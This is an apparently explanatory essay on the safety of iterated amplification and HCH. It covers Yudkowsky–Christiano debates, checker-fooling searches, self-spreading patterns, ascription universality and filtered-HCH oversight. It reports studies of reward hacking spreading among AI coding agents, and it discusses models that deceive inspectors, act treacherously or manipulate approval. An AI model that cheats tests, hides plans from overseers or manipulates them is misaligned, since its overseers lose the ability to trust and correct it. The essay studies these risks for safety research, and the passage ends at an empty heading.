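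Cohen also co-wrote a more cautious proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, with Bengio, Richardson and colleagues. They distinguish predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions to influence events, much as Hubinger distinguishes understanding long-term plans from having long-term goals. They think learning to imitate what humans produce plausibly leads a system to imitate human drives too, such as self-preservation. A system could pick up such a drive without any hidden planner, just because the drive helps explain the text. In HCH, the people answering questions presumably have the same drives, and M might copy those drives along with the forecasts.

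To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues want to train a predictor that has no preference about the effects of its predictions. Their design avoids feedback from the predictor's outputs, once in use, to its training. Amplification has a similar feedback loop, since M's answers help determine its later targets. Fixing the targets before each update removes the direct incentive to exploit the loop, but the loop remains.

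Reinforcement learning could undo whatever safety imitation provides. Engineers often train a language model to predict text and then improve it with rewards, while penalising it for straying too far from the original predictor in the hope that it won't do anything the imitated humans wouldn't do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this penalty doesn't reliably restrain the model when the original only predicts trusted behaviour. If the city rewarded a distilled M for the council's satisfaction, a penalty for departing from HCH's answers might not stop M from learning to flatter the council.

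## Goal-directed processes that arise inside the tree of humans

Even a perfect imitation of HCH is only as safe as HCH. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) argued that a tree of well-meaning people can still be unsafe, and Christiano agreed.

### A bureaucracy that nobody understands

Yudkowsky started from the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. An English speaker sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, producing replies that make sense to Chinese readers. Searle argued that such a system doesn't understand Chinese, because the person inside doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the system can understand Chinese, and he pointed out that if one of the replies is a restaurant order, the dish won't reflect the taste of the person inside, who doesn't know what the characters mean.

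Yudkowsky feared that the good intentions of the people in HCH would have little influence. He asked Christiano what a large tree would look like in practice, and Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, though none of them understands the whole task. Yudkowsky called this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The people were limited to one day because engineers couldn't collect enough training examples if each person had to work for a month.

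In Yudkowsky's view, people's values guide only the things they understand. A clerk who multiplies two numbers for the flood plan can't tell whether the product will help protect the harbour or ruin it.

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the loss (how fast its slope changes in each direction) without writing out the Hessian, a very large table of second derivatives. His workers start the day knowing only arithmetic and are bright enough to understand algebra by evening, when their time runs out. He chose Hessian-free optimisation because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. Acceleration gives people a feel for second derivatives, but he could think of nothing similar that would let someone without calculus use the method in a design, let alone invent it.

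If a tree of these workers invented it, he argued, they would have to be running a more intelligent program step by step, like a dog trained to operate a computer. The workers could refuse to carry out a step, but they wouldn't know when to.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared HCH to ordinary companies, which behave only moderately badly. The commenter attributed this to executives, who understand the whole fairly well even though they rely on managers for the details. The person at the top of the tree for the flood question has a similar overview, at least when the question divides into storms, costs and past failures. Hessian-free optimisation is hard for the tree because nobody in it could follow such an overview.

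### Human transistors

Alex Zhu made a related argument in the comments, using scientists in place of clerks. His example was working out how to upload a human mind to a computer and run it at 10,000 times normal speed. He thought this would require the equivalent of at least a year's reasoning by a competent scientist, including building up new knowledge and drawing conclusions from it.

Zhu found it plausible that 100,000 scientists could do the work if each thought for a week, one after another. He doubted that any number of scientists could do it with ten minutes each. Ten million ten-minute shifts add up to about 190 years of work, but he didn't think they could match one scientist's week unless the scientists became "human transistors", the components of a virtual machine that did the real thinking.

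The difference is how long it takes to catch up. A new scientist might need a day or two to learn what the others have found, leaving most of the week to make progress. Nobody can take in the state of the problem in ten minutes, so the understanding has to be split among many people. Zhu concluded that well-meaning people would either recognise they couldn't run such a virtual mind safely and leave the problem unsolved, or run it anyway and risk a catastrophe.

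Christiano answered that people can divide a theory among themselves, as well as the work. If a theory describes the world as the one thing that satisfies constraints A and B, one person can keep track of A and another of B. He claimed that this works for anything people can write down formally, including calculus, where intuition mostly saves time. He granted that some abilities exist only in a trained brain. An engineer who has learned over decades to judge a levee by walking along it may not be able to break that skill into subquestions, and HCH would have to learn it again from data.

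Another commenter accepted that a tree might carry out almost any computation in this way. But if the workers faithfully follow a procedure, the commenter argued, their values no longer matter and safety depends entirely on the procedure. Choosing a safe procedure seemed to this commenter as hard as the original alignment problem.

Experiments could settle part of the dispute. Christiano expected that within one or two years people would learn to split tasks like Yudkowsky's into tiny pieces without acting as transistors. When somebody asked two years later, he said such demonstrations hadn't appeared. He reported reasonable progress on easier physics questions, though much slower than he had hoped.

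### What Christiano's argument rests on

Christiano thinks a system becomes misaligned because of "specific optimization pressures", and that it needn't go wrong where those pressures are absent. He never claimed that good parts make a good whole. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them into a more capable system without introducing any harmful optimisation, and repeat. The clerk's ignorance is then harmless as long as nothing in the tree selects numbers for a bad purpose.

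One critic replied that there is pressure towards misalignment, since even ordinary employees have different interests from their employers. Christiano answered that he was describing a goal, and that employees are a poor comparison because their evolutionary history and their own thinking lead them to have different interests. This is only partly reassuring, because the people in HCH have the same evolutionary history.

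He also listed three ways harmful optimisation could enter the tree. To keep up with competitors, people might deliberately run powerful searches that they are unable to control. Patterns of thought might spread from person to person simply because they are good at spreading. And a person might start making harmful plans, at random or because of a particular input.

### Searches that find whatever fools the checker

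When a problem seems to need insight, a tree can instead use brute force by generating a vast number of proposals, checking each one and keeping one that passes. But this search selects for proposals that pass the check, whether or not they are good.

Suppose HCH is searching for a new kind of floodgate. Let g be the share of proposals that would work, and f the share of bad proposals that fool the checker. If the checker passes every good proposal, the share of accepted proposals that are good is

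g / (g + (1 − g) f)

If one design in a million is good and the checker wrongly passes one bad design in 100,000, it approves about ten bad designs for every good one, so only about 1/11 of the accepted designs are good. For 99% of them to be good, the checker could wrongly pass only about one bad design in 100 million.

Most of the bad designs that get through would contain ordinary mistakes, such as a hinge that rusts. But a wide enough search will also turn up proposals whose wording misleads the reader, and if the search keeps the proposal with the highest score, these may outscore every accurately described design. Yudkowsky similarly expected that if the tree ended up running a clever search for whatever its members approved of, the search would find ways to manipulate them, even though nobody had intended it.

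A proposal can also do what the checker tests for, and so pass, while doing something else that the checker doesn't test for. Yudkowsky imagined a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and also uses the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. Testing it on any number of cubes would not reveal the signals.

Christiano replies that people may be able to divide up the work of checking a proposal even when they can't divide up the work of finding it. No committee could have had the insight that produced the floodgate, but different people can check whether the hinges would hold, whether the gate closes in time, and whether anything in the proposal seems designed to influence its reader. The checking can use far more people than the search did. It may require further searches, but Christiano expects these to be easier than the original search, so the tree can check them in the same way without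 the process becoming circular. He acknowledges that this only turns the problem of finding a good solution into the problem of checking one securely.

A commenter objected that brute-force search is too slow to compete with other AI systems. Christiano answered that the tree doesn't have to be fast, because training runs only a few of its nodes at a time and M learns to supply the rest.

To stop a proposal from manipulating its readers, the tree can show each person only a small piece of it. In the strictest version discussed, each person receives fewer than 100 bits, roughly a dozen typed characters. This strengthens Zhu's objection, because somebody who sees only a dozen characters of a flood plan acts much like a transistor. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) expects people to behave badly if they receive arbitrarily complex inputs, but recognises that strict limits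 also prevent them from using know-how that they can apply only to large inputs. He hopes that some range of inputs is narrow enough to be safe and still rich enough for the tree to understand what it is doing.

### Patterns that spread and questions that corrupt

A harmful pattern can also arise without any search. Suppose someone in the tree receives a question that ends with a warning to copy the warning into every further question, because leaving it out has caused disasters. If each reader passes it to two helpers, it reaches more than a billion people within 30 levels. People will reword it, and the most persuasive versions will be copied most. If the warning also includes a claim about how many flooded houses are as bad as one flooded hospital, it will change the answers passed back up the tree.

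The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised Christiano's post *Universality and consequentialism within HCH* in the Alignment Newsletter. He wrote that this kind of selection should be much stronger in a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ humans than the natural selection that produced our species. But a pattern improves through repeated copying, so the result depends on how many people it passes through in succession as well as on the size of the tree.

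A question might also turn a normally decent person into a schemer, for instance by convincing them that they must deceive whoever asked it. In an office, a colleague with a different temperament might notice, but everyone in HCH is a copy of the same person, so an argument that corrupts one will probably corrupt any other who reads it.

### Ascription universality

Christiano wants to use HCH to look for harmful processes within itself. This can work only if HCH knows at least as much as the process it is examining. He calls this property ascription universality, and believes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has it.

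The definition compares a question-answering system A with some other computation C. An observer can learn what A believes by asking it. C might hide what it knows, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. For example, an observer could watch a chess program's moves, assume it is trying to win, and infer what it believes about the position. An attribution is unreasonable if the attribution, rather than C, does the hard work of finding the answer. A program that prints "Yes" in reply to everything doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, even though "Yes" is the right answer.

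A's beliefs dominate C's if an observer who learns about both sets of beliefs would always go with A's. Write E for the observer's expectations and E_A and E_C for those of A and C. Then for any bounded quantity X, and any suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[ X | Φ(E_A, E_C) ] = E[ E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C) ]

If A dominates C, and A's estimate of the harbour's yearly flood risk is 20% while C's is 35%, an observer who knows both estimates will say 20%. No fixed system could dominate every possible computation, so Christiano lets A depend on C and writes it as A[C]. The family A[C] is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. He would like A[C] to need only slightly more power than C.

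This would help with the searches described above. HCH might test millions of small programs against old flood records and keep the most accurate one, which could contain a planner that predicts floods correctly until people rely on it. Such a planner must have some idea of how its betrayal would succeed. A universal overseer would know that too, and could reject the program. In Shah's example, an AI plagiarises a novel. An ordinary overseer can't search every book, but a universal one knows which book the AI copied because the AI knows. Christiano kept the definition of universality broad partly to cover any "beliefs" formed by patterns spreading through a large group of people.

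The guarantee is limited because it depends on the observer's beliefs. Someone who considers A universal doesn't expect C to trick A, but could be mistaken. Nobody has shown that HCH is universal, and Christiano thinks a team might behave badly on unusual inputs even if each member sees only safe ones.

Evan Hubinger found another gap, which Shah's newsletter also covers. A network might store something like a lookup table of chances to betray people, produced by an earlier search. The table itself has no beliefs about betrayal, so the overseer would have to be universal with respect to the whole training process. This gap matters for M because distillation can turn a search carried out in the tree into stored answers.

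Shah's summary describes how Christiano would use universality. A modified tree, called filtered-HCH, answers a question in the usual way but examines the record of its work before returning the answer. It looks for the best argument that the record is problematic, then asks whether that argument is good enough to reject the answer. It does this three times and takes a majority vote. If the majority rejects the answer, the tree returns only a special symbol.

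Suppose an HCH computation goes bad with probability ε whatever the question, and a check involves k times as much work. Each check then fails with probability about kε. The majority of three checks is wrong only if at least two fail, which has a probability on the order of k²ε². If ε is one in a million and k is 10, one check fails about once in 100,000 times, but at least two out of three fail only about once in three billion.

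The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. If a particular question reliably corrupts the person, all three checks may fail together, in which case voting doesn't help. Shah didn't fully follow Christiano's answer to this case. He understood Christiano to be hoping that only a small part of the work can be harmful, since well-meaning people carry out the process, and that a tree too small to contain the process could still detect it. Shah wanted a concrete example of such a process, partly to make it easier to judge whether the filter could detect one.

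### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Researchers can watch behaviour spread among copies of an AI model, though nobody has assembled a tree of humans large enough to watch patterns evolve in it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to get past the tests and invited agents to stop and report a problem they couldn't solve. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test.

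Most of the experiments used copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether it had passed an automatic check. The figures below come from several of these experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the automatic check had accepted | 94% |
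| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat reviewed by an AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code which passed the visible tests would count as accepted. Of 68 single agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not shown the sentence.

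The experiment closest to a self-spreading pattern used 12 networks of 256 agents with no acceptance labels. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

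The cheating habit also weakened when agents no longer shared a conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. A fresh agent given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. People in HCH also communicate through limited messages, which might weaken a pattern in the same way.

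Some models never copied an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 saw one 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. In a smaller trial, Mawer (2026, *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, but none removed it either. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models copy more may depend on the setting. Choosing between models here corresponds to choosing which human to copy in HCH.

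Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but a first cheat can also arise on its own. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw that let it fool the automatic grader. Other agents copied the trick from their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34.

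It can be hard to tell from such incidents whether seeing a cheat causes more cheating. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents that found a message board with exploits on it were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's comparisons avoid this problem because the experimenter decided what each agent saw.

Even so, the study is only indirect evidence about a tree of humans. Language models readily adopt methods from the text they are given, whereas a person with a day to think might ask why a test seems to be wrong. Agents in the study saw several teammates' attempts at their own problem, while a person in HCH sees only a question and the answers to their own subquestions. The cheat also had the immediate benefit of passing the test, and a self-spreading warning would have no such benefit. Finally, the study measured copying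 rather than the long selection process that worries Christiano, because five rounds are too few for variants to compete and become better at spreading.

The results apply more directly to Amp(M) in practice, because if a model takes over the human's part, the tree consists of AI copies like Vaid's. About a third of Vaid's agents cheated after a reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw, and the rejected code was still in the record for them to read. Filtered-HCH would hide rejected cheats from the person who asked the question, who receives only the special symbol, but the checkers would still have to read them. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread.

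## Copying errors and feedback between rounds

Even if HCH were safe, M would only be an approximate copy of it. How much that matters depends on the kind of mistakes M makes and what happens to them in later rounds.

### X and only X

Yudkowsky found exact imitation the most interesting idea in Christiano's scheme. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he describes a problem that exact imitation would avoid, which he calls X-and-only-X. In his example, engineers can easily test whether a program solves Rubik's Cubes (X), and they can train an AI to write programs that do so in few moves. They have no similar test for whether a program also does something else, such as sending phone signals (Y). A careful team therefore has to solve a new problem before it starts training, a step that a careless team can skip. Yudkowsky thought such difficulties could together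 add two years to a project.

An exact copy of a trustworthy person would hide a transmitter in a program only if the person would. Yudkowsky asked which measure of distance makes an inexact copy "near" the original. If the copy's outputs differ from the person's by a small numerical amount, a clever adversary can hide a lot in the difference. If the copy behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, it will almost certainly not hide a transmitter. If people merely can't tell the copy from a human, nothing prevents it from doing harm that people can't detect.

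The distillation loss doesn't distinguish between these kinds of error. If M names the northern levee when the target is the eastern one, the loss is the same whether M misjudged a storm or was trying to get more concrete poured.

Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one whose moves a scholar couldn't tell from his. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that copied a human exactly would need all the human's abilities as well as its own, and Yudkowsky thought it would have to be a superintelligence. If so, engineers would have to build a very dangerous system before they could use the scheme meant to make such systems safe.

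Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said he didn't rely on it. He wants imitators that may "mess up all over the place" but whose mistakes never come from harmful optimisation.

### Inspecting the copy

Christiano's plan for achieving this has two parts. The first, informed oversight, uses a smarter agent to judge whether a weaker agent's action was optimised for a harmful side effect. Amplification is supposed to provide the smarter agent. This overseer needs some insight into the weaker agent's reasoning, which might come from a second network that shares the weaker agent's parameters and explains what that agent is doing. The second part, worst-case training, searches for situations in which the agent would do serious harm, or for proof that there are none. Christiano said he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed" if either part proved impossible.

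He saw three ways to approach worst-case training. In adversarial training, another system searches for inputs that make M fail badly, and engineers train M on those inputs. But if each new failure takes twice as long to find as the last, M will still fail in use in ways the testers missed. Verification would prove that no input leads to a catastrophe, but nobody can write down exactly what counts as one.

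The third approach, transparency, is to read M's internal computation. Christiano expected this to catch harmful planning better than ordinary mistakes. Gradient descent makes part of a network capable only if that part does something during training, so any computation a betrayal would use must also run on training questions, where an overseer could observe it.

Hubinger describes two ways to build such inspection into amplification. In one, Amp(M) examines M each time the target changes, using transparency tools and trying to provoke bad behaviour, but M might become deceptive between inspections and learn to hide it. In the other, engineers add Amp(M)'s estimate of the risk of catastrophe to the loss, so that gradient descent steers M away from deception throughout training. M might instead learn to look harmless to its overseer without being harmless.

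*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger's fuller account of the second method, requires only "acceptable" behaviour, so the overseer doesn't have to know which levee is best. This standard is low enough to check but high enough that people could be happy with a model that always met it and did well on average. Hubinger suggests that Amp(M) could check whether M is myopic, which may be easier than looking for deception directly.

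Amp(M) is at least as strong as any target M has learned to copy. But M may become stronger than its targets by doing the same work with less computation. Hubinger considers this necessary for the method to compete with other ways of training AI. Even a stronger overseer could fail if hiding a plan is easier than detecting it.

### How errors add up

The street map shows how imitation errors accumulate. Suppose M₀ is exact, each distillation adds an error of at most d streets to any answer, and M always correctly identifies which distances are within its reach. Let Eₙ be the largest possible error after n rounds.

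When the human asks about neighbours, the smallest reply is off by at most Eₙ₋₁. Adding 1 introduces no new error, and distillation adds at most d:

Eₙ ≤ Eₙ₋₁ + d, so Eₙ ≤ nd

When the human asks about midpoints, the target is the sum of two replies, and both may be wrong:

Eₙ ≤ 2Eₙ₋₁ + d, so Eₙ ≤ (2ⁿ − 1)d

The table gives both bounds for d = 0.01.

| Rounds | Reach, asking about neighbours | Largest error | Reach, asking about midpoints | Largest error |
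|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 streets | 0.01 | 2 streets | 0.01 |
| 3 | 4 streets | 0.03 | 8 streets | 0.07 |
| 5 | 6 streets | 0.05 | 32 streets | 0.31 |
| 10 | 11 streets | 0.10 | 1,024 streets | 10.23 |

After ten rounds, the midpoint rule has a much larger error bound only because it covers much longer distances. Under either rule, the bound is d(L − 1), where L is the longest distance covered. Asking about neighbours would take 1,023 rounds to reach 1,024 streets, and the bound would then also be 10.23.

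A 1% error in a distance matters little to someone planning a long drive, but it can change a decision between two similar distances. If one hospital is 1,020 streets away and another is 1,024, an error of 10 streets could make the farther one look closer.

### Random errors and errors that serve a goal

The midpoint answer for 1,024 streets contains 1,023 distillation errors, 512 from the first round, 256 from the second, and so on down to one from the tenth. If the errors are independent, average zero and have a typical size of 0.01 streets, they mostly cancel out, and their total is typically about √1,023 × 0.01, or 0.32 streets. An error of that size would almost never change the choice of hospital. The total reaches 10.23 streets only if every error is 0.01 streets in the same direction.

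Ordinary errors don't cancel completely, because choosing the smallest sum favours midpoints that M has wrongly rated as close. But this bias affects routes to both hospitals in much the same way, and engineers could detect it by measuring a few routes. A model that optimised for people using one hospital would underestimate distances only on routes to that hospital.

Such errors may barely affect the loss. If M is wrong by 100 streets on one question in a million, its average error rises by 0.0001 streets. The bounds above assume that no answer is off by more than d in any round, while training usually measures the average error.

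Yudkowsky estimated how long it would take to catch a dishonest predictor by comparing it with real people. He imagined a tree of people sending a quadrillion messages, and an attacker who could corrupt the result through any of a billion of them. The predictor then needs to give the fake messages only about a millionth of its probability. Each real message lowers its odds against an honest predictor by about one part in a million. After a million samples, its odds are still 37% of their starting value. Bringing them below a thousandth of that value takes seven million samples, each of which requires a person to think for a day. Christiano expected a cleverer method to need only a fixed number of samples for each bad predictor.

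### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

A mistake can also take an imitator into situations its training didn't cover. If it errs at a rate of ε per step in situations the demonstrator would reach, an older result limits its total error over T steps to T²ε. Better training reduces this limit to Tε when the imitator can recover from mistakes. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the limits are 10 and 0.1. Both results assume that the imitator can start again after each attempt, even a failed one.

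*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) removed this assumption. Its imitator keeps a set of possible models of the demonstrator, weighted by how well each fits what the demonstrator has done. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator.

Suppose one leading model assigns a 70% probability to the human choosing the eastern levee and 30% to the northern levee, while another assigns 50% to each. The imitator chooses the eastern levee with probability 50% and the northern with probability 30%, and queries the human the other 20% of the time.

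If the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action without asking the demonstrator than the demonstrator is to choose it. Asking with probability θ can make an action at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. If θ is 1% at each of 100 steps, no sequence of events becomes more than 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely. The imitator also asks less often as it learns. Cohen and colleagues combine these results to guarantee that a disaster that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator.

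One experiment tested the method on a simulated travel agent with three fussy clients. There were about half a million possible models of the agent's taste in restaurants. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator requested help about 487 times per run, and no client left.

The proven limit on asking is far weaker. For a set A of possible actions, it says that the cubes of the probabilities of asking add up, on average, to at most

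|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

Here w is the initial weight of the true model, and α determines how many models the imitator considers. With two actions, w = 1/100 and α = 1/1,000, the true model has at least a 90% chance of staying among the leading models, but the limit is about 4.8 trillion. The imitator could therefore ask at every step, for trillions of steps, without violating the theorem.

The results also assume realisability, meaning that the true demonstrator is among the imitator's candidate models, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. The guarantees about disasters further require "fairness", meaning that the demonstrator and the environment react to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Roughly, this means that they have no access to the imitator's internal workings.

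A single round of amplification can meet the fairness condition because Amp(Mₙ₋₁) uses a frozen helper and doesn't depend on the new model. The new model's guarantee is then relative to that round's target, not to HCH, so errors can still build up across rounds.

If we treat all the rounds as one long process, the demonstrator's behaviour changes over time, which the theorems allow. But the helpers are now copies of M, and what M has learned depends on which questions it passed to the human. The demonstrator's behaviour therefore depends on the record of who answered what, which violates fairness. An overseer that inspects M also violates fairness.

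The other guarantees, on how often the imitator queries the demonstrator and how closely it eventually matches the demonstrator, don't require fairness, but they do require M's set of models to include a human assisted by M itself. If that set contains only fast programs, M is probably too slow to belong to it, because M has to run many of them.

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), Christiano thought that something like this method could simulate HCH faithfully enough with unlimited computing power, but he worried about how many questions it would need to ask. If a treacherous model takes 100 fewer bits to write down than the honest one, there could be 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models ahead of the honest one. If each betrayed people at a different moment, the imitator might need about 10³⁰ questions to eliminate them all.

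michaelcohen replied that treacherous models would tend to choose the same few important moments, so one question could expose many of them. Christiano answered that a competent one would avoid a moment when others made discovery likely. Cohen also expected treacherous models to be longer than the honest one, because they have to work out the right answer as well as when to depart from it. Christiano pointed out that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

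Vanessa Kosoy sketched a version with a better limit on the number of questions, provided the engineers know the treacherous models' total weight. Christiano accepted this for humans whose answers don't involve chance, but thought the treacherous models might well have 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the honest one.

### More than one stable answer

An error can also become permanent. Training stops changing M once its answers match Amp(M)'s, but several quite different models may meet this condition. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), cousin_it described a "universal answer" that brainwashes the human who reads it into returning the same answer. If every helper gave this answer, every target would repeat it and the imitation error would be zero.

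The midpoint rule has the same problem even without brainwashing. If M doubled every distance, the human would add two doubled distances and get a doubled total, which M would match. M could also answer 0 to every question, since 0 + 0 = 0. The original answers were correct only because M₀ had read the map.

The neighbour rule is safer because the human looks at the map in every round and adds 1. If M started with doubled distances, later rounds would correct them, beginning with the junctions nearest the destination.

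Christiano replied to cousin_it that HCH has no unique definition if questions can lead back to themselves, and that somebody has to rule out the bad solutions. Another commenter, Richard_Kennaway, suggested that the human should ask only questions that are "smaller" than their own in some definite order. A human looking for the best route of at most eight streets could then ask only about routes of at most four, and so on down to single streets, which they would check on the map. Only one set of answers satisfies this rule.

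Such an order is harder to find for the flood plan, because where people build houses depends on which levee they expect the city to build, and the best levee depends on where people build. A false forecast could therefore reinforce itself across several questions, even if nobody intended it.

### Steering later rounds

A model with a goal of its own could exploit this feedback on purpose. For example, a model whose goal was to get more concrete poured could exaggerate the harbour's flood risk whenever the human consulted it. The human would then recommend too many levees, and the next model would learn to do the same. But, as in deceptive alignment, the first model would have to know when it was in training. This could be difficult, since the human's subquestions are also training questions. The next model might also learn the exaggerated answers without learning the goal behind them.

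Hubinger and his co-author give a milder example, in which an imitator gives a person a simple plan because the person will be easier to imitate while carrying it out. They also describe how an agent that gives no weight to future reward might still act for the benefit of later agents. In their example, pressing a button earns an agent 1 point but takes 10 from the next agent. An agent that expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does may refuse to press the button. It forgoes 1 point but concludes that its predecessor also refused, and so did not take 10 points from it.

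Another version of the button takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth. An agent that doesn't know its place in the sequence won't press it if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it comes after the thousandth. In both cases, the agent has to reason about other agents like itself.

### When training selects for steering

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a news recommender may become more accurate by driving away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether training can favour such behaviour in systems too simple to plan it.

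In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 at the next step, and so easy to predict. Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to exploit this. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to predict more than 0.5 for the second number, because learners that happened to do so had easier targets afterwards and were less likely to be replaced.

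The bad prediction is much like the blank answer in amplification. A single series of distillations with fixed targets resembles the ordinary gradient descent that passed the test. But if engineers run twenty series at once and discard those with the highest imitation error every few rounds, a series whose models give useless answers will tend to survive because its targets are easier. This can happen even though every update is myopic. The engineers could avoid it by comparing all the candidates on the same targets, made with a helper that none of them influenced.

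Krueger and colleagues tried a similar remedy, moving learners between copies of the environment so that another learner would benefit from a bad prediction. This brought the behaviour close to normal levels in most of the simple tests but didn't work well in a simulated news recommender.

Their second test used reinforcement learning. An agent chose between defecting, which always gave half a point more immediately, and cooperating, which gave a full point more at the next step. The researchers set the weight on future reward to zero, so the agent should have defected. An agent trained with a simple method that adjusts the policy directly defected. An agent trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It seldom changed its action, so it mostly compared cooperating after it had cooperated, which earned 0,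 with defecting after it had defected, which earned −½. Removing the weight on future reward therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. However, these systems were very small, so the results don't show how often a large language model would behave this way.

Imitation can also select for manipulation when the human chooses which outputs the next model learns from. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* gives the example of a human who runs several copies of M and stops as soon as one produces a plan they like. The next model learns to produce plans like the one the human accepted, and after a few rounds the models may be very good at manipulating the human.

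Suppose 1% of plans are persuasive but bad, the human accepts them twice as often as honest plans, and each new model reproduces the mix of accepted plans. The odds of a bad plan then double every round. Bad plans make up about 14% of plans after four rounds and 91% after ten. This can happen even if no model has the goal of increasing the share of bad plans and M matches its targets perfectly in every round.

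Distillation by reinforcement learning rewards persuasion more directly. In what Hubinger calls approval-based amplification, M learns to maximise Amp(M)'s approval of its answers instead of matching Amp(M)'s own. The overseer reads each answer before scoring it, so the answer can influence its own score in a way that it couldn't influence a fixed target. Hubinger notes that this gives M a direct incentive to fool the human and perhaps to hide information during inspections. The process also no longer has HCH as its limit, because the tree contains models trained to maximise approval.

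If the engineers score each answer once, as in MONA, training doesn't directly reward M for influencing later rounds, but it can still reward M for influencing the scoring. In a comment collected in *All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*, Michael Cohen gives the example of an overseer who discusses a proposed action with many people and AI assistants before scoring it. He argues that the proposal has already affected the world through that conversation. If the engineers instead rewarded M's answers to subquestions according to how much people liked the final flood plan, reinforcement learning would favour answers that steered everyone involved between those answers and the plan. Rewarding M for approval several rounds later would also favour answers that steered its successors.

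Hubinger mentions a form of approval that would restore HCH as the limit, in which the human scores M's answer by how close it is to what they would have said before seeing it. But this would give up the main attraction of approval, because the human could no longer give M credit for a good idea that they would never have had themselves.

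## What language models learn from narrow targets

Krueger and colleagues tested very small systems. Companies now train large language models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so researchers can check how much a narrow target changes the behaviour of a much larger network.

### How close present practice comes to amplification

A language model often answers better if it first writes out its reasoning. Engineers can let it reason at length and then train it to give the conclusion directly. The long reasoning corresponds to amplification, and training on the conclusion is distillation. This is more like giving one person more time than dividing the work among many people. Recursive language models come closer to Amp(M), because the model splits a long input into pieces and calls itself on them.

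Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how companies run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the answers or reasoning from successful attempts, and add them to the training data of later models.

The automatic check is the biggest difference from amplification. Like the result of a game of Go, it comes from outside the model, and nothing similar exists for the flood question. The check can still be wrong. *X-Coder* (2026) trains models for programming contests and rewards a program for the share of tests it passes, but about 5% of the tests had the wrong expected result. The researchers read 700 of the trained model's attempts and found a hack in 60, usually sample answers copied straight into the program. The hacks gained almost nothing, since 59 of the 60 programs failed every hidden test.

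Current practice also has no human at each node whose values a model could absorb, and a count of passed tests contains no value judgements. Unlike distillation on short targets, reinforcement learning usually scores a whole attempt, so it rewards early steps for what they make possible later. Companies also often keep the reasoning in the training data, whereas M is trained only on "The eastern levee".

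### Insecure code and evil numbers

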